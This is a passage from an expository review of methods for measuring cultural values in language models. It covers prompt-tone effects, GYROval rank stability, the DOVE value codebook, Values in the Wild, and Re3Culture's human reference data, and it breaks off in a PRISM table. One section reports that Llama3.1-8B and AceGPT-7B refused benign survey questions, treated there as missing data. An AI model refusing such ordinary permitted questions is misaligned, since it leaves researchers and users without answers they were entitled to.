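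The tone of the instruction alone could also move a model's position on the cultural map. The neutral instruction was to respond to the question. The friendly version included phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", while the combative one demanded a direct and decisive answer. Mistral-7B moved by up to 2.41 units, about the same as the average distance between GPT-4o's default position and the countries in Tao and colleagues' study. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. On average, both the friendly and combative tones pushed models towards self-expression and secular values, so averaging over several tones would not necessarily cancel the effect.

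The name σ_culture is misleading because the quantity is the spread between models, not between human cultures. If the twelve models had agreed more closely about God, with a spread of 0.95 instead of 1.90, Gemma's ratio would have doubled to 3.3 without any change in its own answers. A panel of models that all matched the same population would have very high ratios. The ratio shows whether answers to a question distinguish these particular models. To judge whether the answers can place a model closer to one country than to another, one would need to divide by the spread between countries.

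A question can also have a low ratio even when a model's answers to it change with the wording. On the question about homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its initial answer in 25 of the 29 other wordings, but the question's ratio was only 0.57 because the models differed so much from one another.

### Refusals as missing data

Refusals, like variation, are an obstacle. Those that left Llama3.1-8B and AceGPT-7B without a position on the cultural map also affected three of the ratios. Nguyen and Ahmad left these three ratios undefined, so 117 of the 120 combinations remain. Counting the refusals as zero variation would have made the models seem perfectly stable on the questions they did not answer.

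Partial refusals are easier to miss than complete ones. AceGPT-7B gave a usable answer about the importance of God under only four of the 30 wordings. Those four answers were identical, so its measured variation across wordings is zero.

Researchers can try to fill in missing answers or reword questions to avoid them, but both approaches affect the result. When Nguyen and Ahmad filled in AceGPT-7B's missing answer on national pride with the middle of the scale, the model landed near East Asia and Eastern Europe despite its training on Arabic text, partly because of the value they chose. They had also tried to get around AceGPT-7B's refusals by asking about "the role of God". The question's median ratio was 1.45 with this wording, the worst of the ten, and 0.95 with the survey's original wording.

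Questions about concrete situations may lead to fewer refusals. In the English test of *GYROval*, which asks models to choose between two courses of action, only 1.8 percent of answers were missing, and most of these were blank or unreadable. Replacing them with the model's most common answer to the same item barely changed the results. Because the models and questions also differ, the comparison only suggests that the format helps.

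### Stable ranks, moving scores

*GYROval* partly defends value measurement by suggesting that models' scores may change while their ranking stays much the same. It has 224 short scenarios, each with two legitimate courses of action. One set contrasts obedient with emancipative values, and the other contrasts sacred with secular values. A model's score is the share of its choices that are emancipative or secular. The scenarios cover seven themes and put the model in four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf, and judging another person's behaviour.

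Twenty models tested in English scored an average of 0.573 when they acted as agents and 0.797 when they judged others, a difference of 22 percent of the scale. The average also varied by theme, from 0.549 for science to 0.756 for family. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the mix of scenarios used.

To see whether the order of the models held, the researchers ranked them separately in each condition and calculated Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between several rankings. With m rankings of n models and no ties:

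W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank sum and the average rank sum. If three models rank 1, 2, 3 in one condition and 1, 3, 2 in another, their rank sums are 2, 5 and 5, with an average of 4, so S = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and W = 72 / 96 = 0.75. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Random rankings give an average W of 1/m, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance for two conditions but indicates real agreement for seven.

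| What changed | Conditions | Models | W, obedient–emancipative | W, sacred–secular | Average for random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 20 | 0.740 | 0.510 | 0.25 |
| Theme | 7 | 20 | 0.651 | 0.497 | 0.14 |
| Language (English or Russian) | 2 | 11 | 0.951 | 0.895 | 0.50 |
| Temperature | 2 | 11 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.50 |

Every value is well above chance. Agreement was weakest across roles on the sacred–secular axis, where the average correlation between two rankings was 0.35. Different roles use different scenarios, so even perfectly stable models would have reached only about 0.56.

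The models' ranking was more stable across roles at the extremes than in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role on both axes, while T-lite, a Russian model, moved between 4th and 19th place on the emancipative axis. The results support concluding that one model is usually more emancipative than another when the two are far apart, but not when they are close together in the middle of the ranking.

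Stable ranks don't show that a model matches a population, because that depends on the scores themselves. Suppose a community would choose the emancipative option 70 percent of the time. A model that scored 0.57 as an agent and 0.80 as a judge would be too obedient in one role and too emancipative in the other, even if its rank never changed. *GYROval* has no human data for this comparison.

The test also did not vary prompt wording or option order, both of which caused trouble in the other studies. The option order was fixed after a small pilot found that it had no substantial effect. Where the researchers could identify which option counted towards the score, it came second 91.5 percent of the time. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore score high under every role and theme, and its rank would be stable because of the option's position. The position effects that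 Chetvergov and colleagues found make this a realistic possibility.

### Questionnaires and free text

If a questionnaire captures a model's general priorities, the same priorities should appear when the model writes freely. Chetvergov and colleagues tested this by having models complete a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values and write short answers to 5,144 situations. Another model scored the answers for the same values. Across the 14 configurations with usable data, the median correlation between the questionnaire and free-text rankings of the values was 0.037, with a range from −0.18 to 0.46.

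Self-direction ranked first in the questionnaire but fifth in the free text, and universalism dropped from second to ninth. Conformity rose from ninth to third. Power was last in both.

This near-zero correlation can't be attributed to the answer format alone, because the questionnaire and the situations also differ in content. Chetvergov and colleagues expected a weak match for this reason. They also tested three formats on the same situations: rating one response at a time, choosing between two, and writing freely.

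| Formats compared | Same situations? | Configurations | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | Yes | 17 | 0.73 |
| Choices and free text | Yes | 23 | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free text | Yes | 18 | 0.44 |
| Questionnaire and free text | No | 14 | 0.04 |

When the situations are held constant, the value profiles from rating, choosing and writing are clearly related, though the profile from writing still differs from the other two. In one situation about a divorce, GLM-4.7 rated a response about personal growth and a support network highest, but preferred another response when it had to choose. When it wrote its own advice, it suggested consulting a lawyer and making a plan.

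The free-text profiles have a weakness too, because they depend on the model that scores them. The main scorer found no value in almost half of the written answers, while an alternative called FULCRA found several values in nearly every one. The scorers also ranked different values highest. Because the main scorer left so many texts without a value, none of the comparisons with free text met the researchers' standard for sufficient data.

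## How a value codebook is built from text

A test based on free writing needs a way to identify the values expressed in a text. The scoring models that Chetvergov and colleagues compared produced widely different results at this step. A value codebook makes the step explicit by providing a fixed set of value codes, which are named categories such as "Filial Devotion" that a person or a program can assign to passages. The shares of the codes in a group's writing form a value profile, which researchers can compare with the profile of a model's writing.

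### Coding by hand

In what social scientists call coding, a coder reads a passage and attaches a code, which is a word or short phrase that captures something important in it. The codebook defines each code so that others can apply it the same way. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice as a cycle in which researchers jot down first impressions, turn them into provisional codes, and then add, revise or reorganise codes as they read more.

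Take an invented passage:

> My mother can't manage the stairs any more, so I have moved back home. My brother thinks a care home would be easier. But she sat up with me through every fever, and I want to look after her myself.

One coder might label this "duty to parents", another "gratitude" and another "self-sacrifice". Because all of these are defensible, researchers usually have several people code the same passages independently and measure how often they agree. Some agreement would occur by chance, so they often report Cohen's kappa:

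κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two coders decide whether "Filial Devotion" applies to each of 100 passages. Both say yes to 20 and no to 60, and each says yes to 10 that the other rejects, so they agree on 80 percent. Each says yes 30 percent of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 indicate moderate agreement and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial agreement. A high kappa means that the coders apply the codes consistently, even if the codes are not the right ones.

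### Where the categories come from

The most direct source of categories is an existing theory. Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-GLOBE*, took theirs from GLOBE, a framework for comparing cultures that draws on 17,370 survey responses from 62 societies. GLOBE has nine dimensions: performance orientation, power distance, institutional collectivism, in-group collectivism, gender egalitarianism, uncertainty avoidance, assertiveness, future orientation and humane orientation. They compared four Chinese models with four American ones, all long superseded, and used a "jury" of language models to evaluate the models' open-ended answers. They concluded that open-ended tasks were a more promising way to study cultural values than closed questions.

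A theory supplies definitions that researchers can turn into a scoring rubric, and often human data for comparison. But every text then has to fit the theory's categories. GLOBE defines in-group collectivism as the pride, loyalty and cohesiveness that people express "in their organizations or families", so the passage about the mother would count towards the same dimension as one about loyalty to an employer.

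Psychologists have also derived categories from vocabulary, on the hypothesis that a language develops words for the values that matter to its speakers. In this psycho-lexical approach, they collect value words from dictionaries, remove synonyms and ask people to rate the rest. They then use statistics to group words whose ratings rise and fall together. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, automated the procedure and applied it to text written by language models:

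1. One model breaks the text into short statements that express a value.
2. Another model, Kaleido, names the values behind each statement.
3. A filter removes near-duplicates and keeps the more frequent name.
4. A third model measures how strongly each of 693 test subjects supports each value.
5. Principal component analysis, the method behind the cultural map, reduces the values to a few factors.

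The five resulting factors were social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. They predicted the relative safety of language models better than Schwartz's values did, which suggests that they capture something real about models. They are less suitable for comparing models with people, because they describe how models differ from one another. The 693 subjects were only 33 models, each under 21 prompts that steered it towards particular values, so some of the correlations behind the factors may come from the prompts.

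The measuring step comes from *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024). A fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B estimates whether a statement is relevant to a value and how likely it is to support or oppose it. If the probability of support is 0.85 and the probability of opposition is 0.05, the statement scores 0.80. An author's score is the average over all relevant statements. On 200 test items about values excluded from its training, the model classified relevance correctly in 90 percent of cases and direction in 91.5 percent.

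Older tools count words from a list. In one blog post, such a list missed the blogger's desire for achievement, which showed in delight at a teacher's praise, and counted the word "money" as a sign of valuing power. When Ye, Xie and colleagues applied both methods to 791 blogs, the scores for the same four broad values correlated positively, as expected, but only at 0.04 to 0.09. Two methods can therefore produce almost unrelated value profiles from the same texts, even when both use Schwartz's categories.

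A third option is to extract values from a large body of text and cluster them into categories. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations between users and Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the response required subjective judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then described each value shown in Claude's replies in one to four words, which produced 3,307 distinct labels. The researchers grouped these by meaning into 266 clusters, then 26, then 5, and edited the cluster names by hand.

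| Top-level category | What it covers | Share of value expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | Efficiency, quality, use of resources | 31.4% |
| Epistemic | Knowledge, logic, intellectual rigour | 22.2% |
| Social | Relationships, community, respect | 21.4% |
| Protective | Safety, security, prevention of harm | 13.9% |
| Personal | Growth, autonomy, self-expression | 11.1% |

The distribution of values reflects Claude's job as an assistant. Practical and epistemic values make up more than half of the total, and the most common value, helpfulness, appeared in 23.4 percent of the conversations. The 3,307 labels include "filial piety", but it is one of many rare ones. The researchers chose in advance to have five top-level categories, so that number is not a finding.

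Six reviewers checked the extraction on 80 other conversations and agreed with the labels 98.8 percent of the time. However, they were reviewing a model's answers instead of coding from scratch, and Huang and colleagues did not measure agreement between reviewers. They also warn that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in its own replies, and that English labels may underrepresent other cultures' perspectives.

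Their reviewers also had trouble separating a model's own values from those the task calls for, a problem for any codebook for model-written text. If a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, "religious devotion" may be a value of Claude's or just part of the task. The same ambiguity arises when a persona prompt tells a model to write as a Korean.

### The texts behind DOVE

Lee and colleagues also derived their codes from text, but they used essays, blogs and forum posts by people in China, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The codebook is part of their evaluation method, DOVE (Distributional Open-ended Value-coding based Evaluation). DOVE measures the distance between human and model texts using unbalanced optimal transport, a relative of the Wasserstein distance that allows some probability to stay unmatched at a penalty.

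The researchers gathered texts from existing datasets and web crawls, and removed advertisements, catalogues and other unsuitable pages. A language model searched the remaining 1.72 million documents for subjective, value-related writing. A model also wrote an English topic for each document, such as "the qualities of a good partner in a romantic relationship". After merging equivalent topics and checking the matches, the researchers had 824 topics, each with at least one document from every country.

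The codebook was built using a subset of 522 topics that excluded very personal ones, such as "reflections on the arrival of autumn". Essays on the same topics by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick were added.

| Source | Full collection | Used to build the codebook |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,277 | 3,575 |
| China | 4,951 | 3,612 |
| Japan | 1,662 | 1,008 |
| South Korea | 1,323 | 915 |
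| Language models | – | 1,566 |
| Total | 15,213 | 10,676 |

The models wrote in English and contributed more documents than Japanese or Korean authors did. Together, American and model-written texts make up 48 percent of the material. Requiring every topic to appear in all four countries makes comparisons fairer, but it excludes concerns that people write about in only one of them. Two graduate students reviewed 100 topics and agreed that all of them could elicit values. In 73.5 percent of their judgements, they thought a topic could also reveal differences between countries.

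### From a text to its codes

The first step is extraction. GPT-5.2 reads a document, states the author's final position in one sentence, and lists the values the author endorses. Each value gets a short name and a one-sentence description, and DOVE uses the description, called a value expression. The prompt tells the model to leave out beliefs, attitudes and any view that the author mentions only for contrast. From the passage about the mother, it might extract two expressions:

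- "The author values caring for an ageing parent in person."
- "The author values repaying the care received from parents."

The brother's preference for a care home would not appear, because the author rejects it.

OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-large then converts each expression into a list of numbers, so that expressions with similar meanings lie close together. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN finds dense groups of at least five expressions. Stray expressions join the nearest group, and nearly identical groups merge. Each remaining group becomes a code, and GPT-5.2 names it based on its most central expressions. The first codebook had 1,309 codes. Several had nearly the same meaning, including "Filial Respect", "Filial Piety", "Filial Reverence" and "Filial Responsibility".

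DOVE doesn't force an expression into a single code. It divides the expression among codes according to similarity, then averages over all the expressions in the document:

q(k | x) = (1/M′) × Σⱼ softmaxₖ[ sim(vⱼ, cₖ) / σ² ]

The result, q(k | x), is the weight of code k in document x. M′ is the number of expressions, and sim(vⱼ, cₖ) is the similarity between expression j and the centre of code k. Softmax turns the similarities into positive shares that add up to 1. σ is the average spread of the clusters, and a smaller σ concentrates the weight on the closest codes.

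Suppose the codebook had only three codes, σ² were 0.1, and the similarities were 0.80, 0.82 and 0.70 for the first expression and 0.78, 0.74 and 0.70 for the second. The passage would then have these weights:

| Code | Caring in person | Repaying care | Whole passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filial Respect | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Filial Piety | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Family Harmony | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

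The weights can show how essays on the same topic differ. In an essay by Llama 4 Maverick on how parents should manage children's use of computers, 79.5 percent of the weight was on "Child Digital Safety". A Chinese author's essay had 36.4 percent on that code and 27.3 percent on "Child Autonomy", followed by "Mutual Respect" and "Intellectual Curiosity". These weights reflect a real difference in the advice, since the Chinese author recommends trusting children and letting them make mistakes, while the model's essay concentrates on rules and supervision. One pair of essays is not evidence about Chinese parents in general.

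The assignment is also sometimes wrong. An American blogger wrote that people should believe whatever they like about the afterlife. GPT-5.2 extracted four expressions about freedom of belief and tolerance, none of which concerned time, yet "Time Autonomy" received 14.9 percent of the weight. Perhaps the centre of that code was close to those of other codes about autonomy.

### Scoring a codebook

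To judge a codebook, DOVE tests whether its codes preserve enough information to recreate the documents. A second model, GPT-4.1 nano, receives a document's topic and a set of its codes with their weights, and must write a new text that embodies those values without naming them. For the passage about the mother, it might receive the topic "caring for ageing parents" with "Filial Respect" and "Filial Piety". The new text would lack details such as the stairs and the fevers, but it should express a similar outlook. Because the model receives the topic, the codes don't need to convey the subject matter.

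Lee and colleagues borrow the idea from rate–distortion theory, which studies how far one can compress a message without losing too much of it. Here the document is the message and the codes are its compressed form. The best codebook C minimises:

L(C) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Σⱼ q(sⱼ | xᵢ) × d(xᵢ, sⱼ) − β₁ × M × H(z | xᵢ) ] + β₂ × M × H(z)

The codebook's score is −L(C), so a higher score is better. N is the number of documents, sⱼ is one set of codes sampled for document xᵢ, z is a single code, and M is the number of codes in a set. H is entropy, which is low when a few codes have most of the weight and high when the weight is evenly spread. The objective has three parts:

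- **Reconstruction error.** The dissimilarity d is the negative of the average similarity between a document and its reconstructions. It is lower when the codes allow a closer reconstruction.
- **Variety within a document.** H(z | xᵢ) has a minus sign, so the objective favours giving a document several codes instead of concentrating on one.
- **Redundancy across the corpus.** H(z) measures how widely the whole corpus spreads its weight over the codebook. Its plus sign penalises a codebook that divides the same material among many codes.

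If the corpus used every code equally, H(z) would be the natural logarithm of the number of codes, which is 7.18 for 1,309 codes and 5.36 for 213. Shrinking the codebook therefore reduces the penalty, but it only improves the score if the reconstructions don't become much worse. The formula for this third part encourages concentrating on fewer codes. Lee and colleagues describe it that way in one place, but in another they say it encourages the use of all codes.

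They set β₁ to 0.3 and β₂ to 0.08 after having GPT-4.1 nano rate samples of the coding from 1 to 5. They used three sets of codes per document and three reconstructions for each set.

One approximation in the formula is questionable. The exact entropy of a set of codes is hard to calculate, so the researchers replace it with M times the entropy of a single code. Their proof relies on repeated draws rarely producing the same code, which they justify by assuming that the corpus as a whole uses the codes fairly evenly. But each document's codes are drawn using its own weights, which can be very uneven. For the Llama essay, two independent draws would pick the same code about 65 percent of the time. The formula still gives each candidate codebook a score, but its reward for variety within such focused documents is unreliable.

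### Splitting and merging codes

DOVE scores the codebook, revises it, and repeats the process. It measures each code's usage by summing the code's weight across all documents, then converts that sum to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the mean across codes.

A code with a z-score below −0.5 is rarely used, so DOVE merges it with the code whose centre is closest. For example, it merged "Altruistic Helping" and "Selfless Service" into "Prosocial Service". A code with a z-score above 1 is overused and may be too broad. If the reconstruction error of its documents also stays high, DOVE splits the code's expressions into two groups. "Curious Openness", for example, became "Intellectual Curiosity" and "Intellectual Openness". GPT-5.2 names the new codes.

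The published rule for splitting codes is unclear. The algorithm splits overused codes whose error has not fallen, but the experimental settings select those whose error has fallen by more than 1 percent over two rounds. Anyone reproducing the codebook would have to choose between the two rules.

The merging rule helps to explain why "Filial Devotion" had replaced "Filial Respect" and "Filial Piety" by the fourth round, when the codebook had shrunk to 213 codes. The weight of expressions about parents was split among several near-duplicate codes, which reduced the usage of each one and made a merger more likely. The process could run for up to ten rounds and cost roughly $30 for extraction and $10 for each round.

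Merging codes can also change how much weight a theme receives. In the invented example, the two filial codes together had 82 percent of the passage's weight. If "Filial Devotion" replaces them and is as similar to each expression as the closer of the two was, it receives 73 percent, and "Family Harmony" rises from 18 to 27 percent. Under the softmax formula, a theme with several near-duplicate codes gets extra weight, so merging them makes the profile more accurate as well as shorter. For the same reason, splitting a broad code can increase the weight of its theme.

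Merging the two codes also hides the difference between feeling responsible for a parent's care and feeling reverence for the parent. A person may feel one without much of the other, so under a single code, a community that stresses responsibility could look the same as one that stresses reverence.

### The human check

Four annotators with training in psychology, all native Korean speakers proficient in English, assessed the finished codebook. They judged whether the assigned codes reflected the values in 50 documents (15 by Korean authors, 15 by English-language authors and 20 by language models). They also judged whether each of 100 codes was meaningful and whether it was redundant.

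| Question | Favourable judgements | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do the codes reflect the document's values? | 92.4% | 0.562 |
| Is the code meaningful? | 77.2% | 0.598 |
| Is the code free of overlap with others? | 78.8% | 0.823 |

Lee and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.661, which counts as substantial agreement. High agreement on the question about overlap, the easiest of the three to answer by comparing names, raised the average considerably. Agreement on the other two was only moderate. The annotators initially disagreed about 20 of the 50 documents and judged these again with more detailed guidelines.

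More than a fifth of the judgements went against the codes on meaning, and a similar share on overlap, so the optimisation did not remove all the weak or redundant codes. The high approval for the assigned codes is encouraging, but the annotators saw the codes before judging them and might have chosen different ones on their own. A kappa between annotators measures how much they agree with one another, not with DOVE.

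In a separate check of the extraction step, three annotators first marked the core values in 50 documents themselves. They then judged 90.6 percent of GPT-5.2's expressions appropriate, but the model had captured all of a document's core values in only 80 percent of cases. Neither check included documents by Chinese or Japanese authors, who wrote 43 percent of the texts used to build the codebook.

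### Is the codebook free of a predefined value system?

Lee and colleagues did not begin their codebook with a list such as Schwartz's ten values, so their method can find codes that a general theory would miss, such as "Filial Devotion" or "Contemplative Solitude". They say that they build the codebook "without being tied to any predefined value system", but language models make decisions at nearly every stage.

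| Task | Model |
|---|---|
| Select subjective documents | gpt-oss-120b |
| Check that added documents fit their topics | GPT-4o mini |
| Extract value expressions | GPT-5.2 |
| Measure similarity of meaning | text-embedding-3-large |
| Name the codes | GPT-5.2 |
| Reconstruct documents | GPT-4.1 nano |
| Judge settings for the objective | GPT-4.1 nano |
| Write additional essays | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 4 Maverick |

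All of these models come from OpenAI, except two of the three essay writers. If they share a tendency to overlook a value, or to describe it in a particular way, no later step is likely to correct it. The reconstruction test isn't an independent check, because it gives higher scores to codes that another OpenAI model can turn into recognisable text. Lee and colleagues later tried other models for extraction, with the codebook unchanged, but those were also from OpenAI.

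The prompts also contain assumptions about values. The extraction prompt defines a value, distinguishes it from a belief or an attitude, and gives seven example names, including "individual autonomy" and "humility". The naming prompt repeats all seven and adds an eighth. Both "Individual Autonomy" and "Humility" are among the 100 codes that Lee and colleagues list. The examples may have led to these codes, but neither value is surprising in personal essays. Running the prompts with different examples would show how much influence the examples have.

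A more consequential instruction tells GPT-5.2 not to compare specific values or use the word "over" in its descriptions, so that the expressions stay simple enough to cluster. However, much of the research on values concerns priorities, and the author who chose a mother's care over convenience expressed a priority. DOVE can record that a text endorses both family and independence, and how much weight each receives, but not which one the author would give up.

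The 100 listed codes are slanted toward the self. Ten contain the word "self", among them "Self-Compassion", "Self-Expression" and "Self-Actualization", and another is "Courageous Nonconformity". None names obedience, power or status, all of which matter in the established theories, though the remaining 113 codes may include them. The slant could also come from the texts, since people who write online about love, loss and personal growth have little reason to praise obedience. It at least suggests that a codebook derived from data can have gaps as large as those of a theory, and that these gaps are harder to notice because nobody chose them.

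The model-written essays, which make up 15 percent of the texts, help the codebook represent values that models express more often than people do. Without them, a model's typical themes might have no code of their own and be assigned to the nearest human one. But including them also means that the categories DOVE uses to evaluate models come partly from other models' writing. When Lee and colleagues used DOVE to evaluate 12 models, they left out the three essay writers, though the 12 include a smaller Llama model and a model from OpenAI.

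Researchers could test the claim by building two more codebooks from the same human texts, one with models from a different developer and one with human coders who read Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English. If both produced similar codes and ranked models in a similar order, the use of OpenAI's models would make little difference. Lee and colleagues did not run this comparison.

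## Which people, situations and signals supply the human reference

DOVE compares models with texts that people had already published online, which often reveal little about their writers. Researchers can instead recruit people and ask them, but they must then choose the participants, the situations participants judge, and the kind of answer that counts as evidence of a value. Each choice affects the human reference, and therefore the score of every model compared with it. Yao and colleagues built Re3Culture to measure these effects.

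### How Re3Culture works

The participants came from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Local annotation companies recruited them, because Prolific, a platform academics often use, had only dozens of people available in China and Singapore. Applicants had to show consistent signs of belonging to the culture, such as nationality, length of residence, main language, family background and how they identified themselves. They also needed some familiarity with language models. The recruiters sought a mix of ages and genders in every country, a mix of regions in China, Japan and South Korea, and a mix of ethnic groups in Singapore.

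| Culture | Participants | Situated answers | Distinct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 210 | 2,047 | 1,500 |
| Japan | 186 | 1,314 | 880 |
| South Korea | 186 | 1,167 | 706 |
| Singapore | 342 | 1,874 | 1,133 |
| Total | 924 | 6,402 | 4,219 |

Yao and colleagues describe the sample as over 700 people, but their own count of the data files, shown here, is higher.

Each participant completed two questionnaires, one on Schwartz's ten values and one on Hofstede's six dimensions. Then, for each of a series of topics, they wrote three to five principles that people in their culture are expected to follow and chose a question about a concrete situation. They could only answer a question they rated at least 4 out of 5 for importance to their culture, distinctiveness and plausibility. They selected the values that mattered from a short list, added any that were missing, ranked them, and wrote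 a response based on the ranking. The lists came from a codebook of 396 values, which the researchers built with a method adapted from DOVE.

Participants did all this twice, first as they thought their community would judge the situation and then for themselves. One Singaporean considered whether a person should stay in the background. This participant thought the community would put modesty first, followed by rewarding competence and maintaining social harmony. The participant's own top three were rewarding competence, personal growth and being genuine, in that order.

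Language models selected the questions that participants could choose from. The candidates came from chatbot logs, existing datasets and model-generated questions. GPT-5.2 kept those whose answers depend on values, although in a test against human labels it identified only 43 of 55 such questions. Further filters required evidence that people face the situation, a link to established theories of values, and substantially different answers from models playing members of different cultures. If the models wrongly give similar answers for all cultures, participants never see the question. Because the filters favour disagreement, Re3Culture can't show how much these cultures differ on ordinary questions.

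Another limitation, shown in the table, is that there are only about 1.5 answers per question, and no question has more than three respondents in a culture. One or two answers are too few to show how a community's judgements are distributed, so Yao and colleagues have to pool answers across questions. Pooling mixes disagreement between people with differences between situations.

### Substituting one group for another

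To compare groups on the Schwartz questionnaire, Yao and colleagues averaged each person's ratings for each value, on a scale from 0 to 5, and subtracted the person's mean across all ten values. This removes the tendency of some people to rate everything highly. Averaging over a group's members gives the group's profile, and the distance between groups G and H is the mean absolute difference (MAD) between their profiles:

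MAD = (1/10) × Σⱼ |Gⱼ − Hⱼ|

The MAD was 0.354 between cultures and 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture. On this measure, replacing one age or ethnic group with another changes the reference 86 percent as much as replacing one country with another. A study that recruits only young city-dwellers in Japan could therefore introduce an error almost as large as using another country's data would.

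Some of the difference between demographic groups is probably noise, because the groups are smaller than the national samples. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, two random groups of 30 people from the same population would have an expected MAD of about 0.16, compared with 0.06 for two groups of 200. Yao and colleagues partly address this by comparing the full sample with random subsets of 20 to 80 percent of its members. These subsets were closer to the full sample than demographic groups or other cultures were, so the composition of a sample matters as well as its size. However, even 20 percent of the Japanese or Korean sample is 37 people, so a demographic group smaller than that could still look distinctive by chance.

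The comparison also depends on which cultures the study includes. All four are Asian, and China, Japan and South Korea share a Confucian heritage. If the study included Sweden or Nigeria, differences between cultures might be much larger than those within them.

Even the full sample is an imperfect standard. Yao and colleagues sought enough people from each group to capture variation, but did not try to match national proportions exactly. They also excluded people unfamiliar with language models, which may have removed some older or less educated residents. The participants' average therefore does not estimate the national average unless researchers reweight the data, and reweighting cannot add back the people who were screened out.

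### What people value and what they think others value

The same people reported their own values and their community's, so differences between the two cannot come from who took part. People know their own priorities better than their neighbours', and their picture of the community may exaggerate its most visible norms, repeat stereotypes or lag behind social change.

Suppose most young adults in a town value independence, but each believes the others expect obedience to parents. A survey of their personal values would show that they favor independence, while a survey of perceived community values would show obedience. Both results would be accurate, but a model that matched one would not match the other.

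Whether personal values or perceived community values are the right reference depends on how the model is used. A model that stands in for survey respondents should match personal values, because most survey questions are about those. A model that reflects community expectations may be more useful to someone who wants to know how relatives will react to a divorce. The distinction also matters for persona prompts, because the simulated respondents in Re3Culture were generally closer to perceived community values than to personal ones.

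The project's quality rules may have widened the gap in the situated answers. Reviewers looked more closely at participants whose two perspectives were very similar in at least 60 percent of their answers, and asked for revisions if the share was above 80 percent, so people who shared their community's values might have had to invent differences. Reviewers also returned community answers they thought were stereotyped or represented only a very small minority. The similarity rule did not apply to the questionnaires, so the gap there is better evidence.

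### Questionnaires and concrete situations

Most studies in this field use surveys that ask about values in general terms. Yao and colleagues tested whether such answers predict which value a person puts first in a particular situation. GPT-5.4 assigned each value participants selected to one of Schwartz's ten values. When someone ranked a security value first and also selected a self-direction value, the questionnaire counted as correct if that person had scored security above self-direction on it.

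The questionnaires ordered about 53 percent of such pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. They did better than the questionnaires of other participants with very different profiles, so they contain some information about people's priorities in specific situations, but not much.

The test is hard because it only compares a participant's top value with the others selected for the same question, and participants selected fewer than three values on average. A questionnaire might be better at predicting which values a person considers relevant at all. The questionnaire has only 21 items for ten values, so the profiles are noisy. Any mistakes by GPT-5.4 would also push the result towards 50 percent.

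Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found a somewhat stronger link in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They gave 47 Americans a 40-item version of the Schwartz questionnaire and about 110 everyday dilemmas based on Reddit posts. Each dilemma had four possible actions, each representing a different value. Questionnaire scores and choices correlated at 0.41. Noise again explains part of the weakness, because participants who saw the same dilemma twice chose the same action only 69 percent of the time. Still, people as well as language models show a gap between questionnaire answers and behaviour, so a model with such a gap may resemble people in this respect even if its values differ from theirs.

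Priorities also vary by topic. Yao and colleagues converted each ranking into shares that add up to 100 percent and averaged them across the four cultures:

| Topic | Conformity | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Law, rights and social justice | 20.1% | 15.3% |
| Personal life choices and direction | 11.5% | 36.1% |

Conformity outweighs self-direction on legal topics, but self-direction has three times the weight of conformity on life choices. A single profile for each culture would hide this reversal. The exact shares depend partly on which values participants could choose from, because each question had its own list, drawn from models' answers to that question. For example, a question about careers is more likely to come with options about personal freedom.

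The reversal is compatible with Schwartz's view that values apply across situations, since a topic can make one value more relevant than another. But a questionnaire that gives each person one ranking can't capture such changes. *Value Faces* (2026) notes that the standard Schwartz questionnaire also doesn't show whether the priorities people express depend on whom they are talking to.

The choice of situations can itself reflect culture. Participants from all four countries often chose questions about family, education, work and life choices. Singaporeans chose religion and politics about two percentage points more often than the four-country average, and Chinese participants chose family about one point more often. These differences are small, partly because participants had to cover a different subtopic each time. The countries differed more clearly in the subtopics participants chose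 within some broad topics, such as arts and traditions.

### Preferences between responses

Developers often train models on human preferences. People compare responses to the same prompt, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), this practice rests on the presumption that choices between pairs of responses are a suitable basis for human values. If that is correct, researchers could learn a community's values by collecting its members' preferences.

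Yao and colleagues tested it on data from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They rated up to four responses to their opening message, continued with the model they rated highest, and then commented on the conversation. In some conversations, they had to raise a subject that reflected their values or was controversial in their community. For 775 of these conversations, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label the reasons people gave in their comments for preferring a response. A comment could have several labels.

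| Reason | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factuality | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the user's values | 11.4% |

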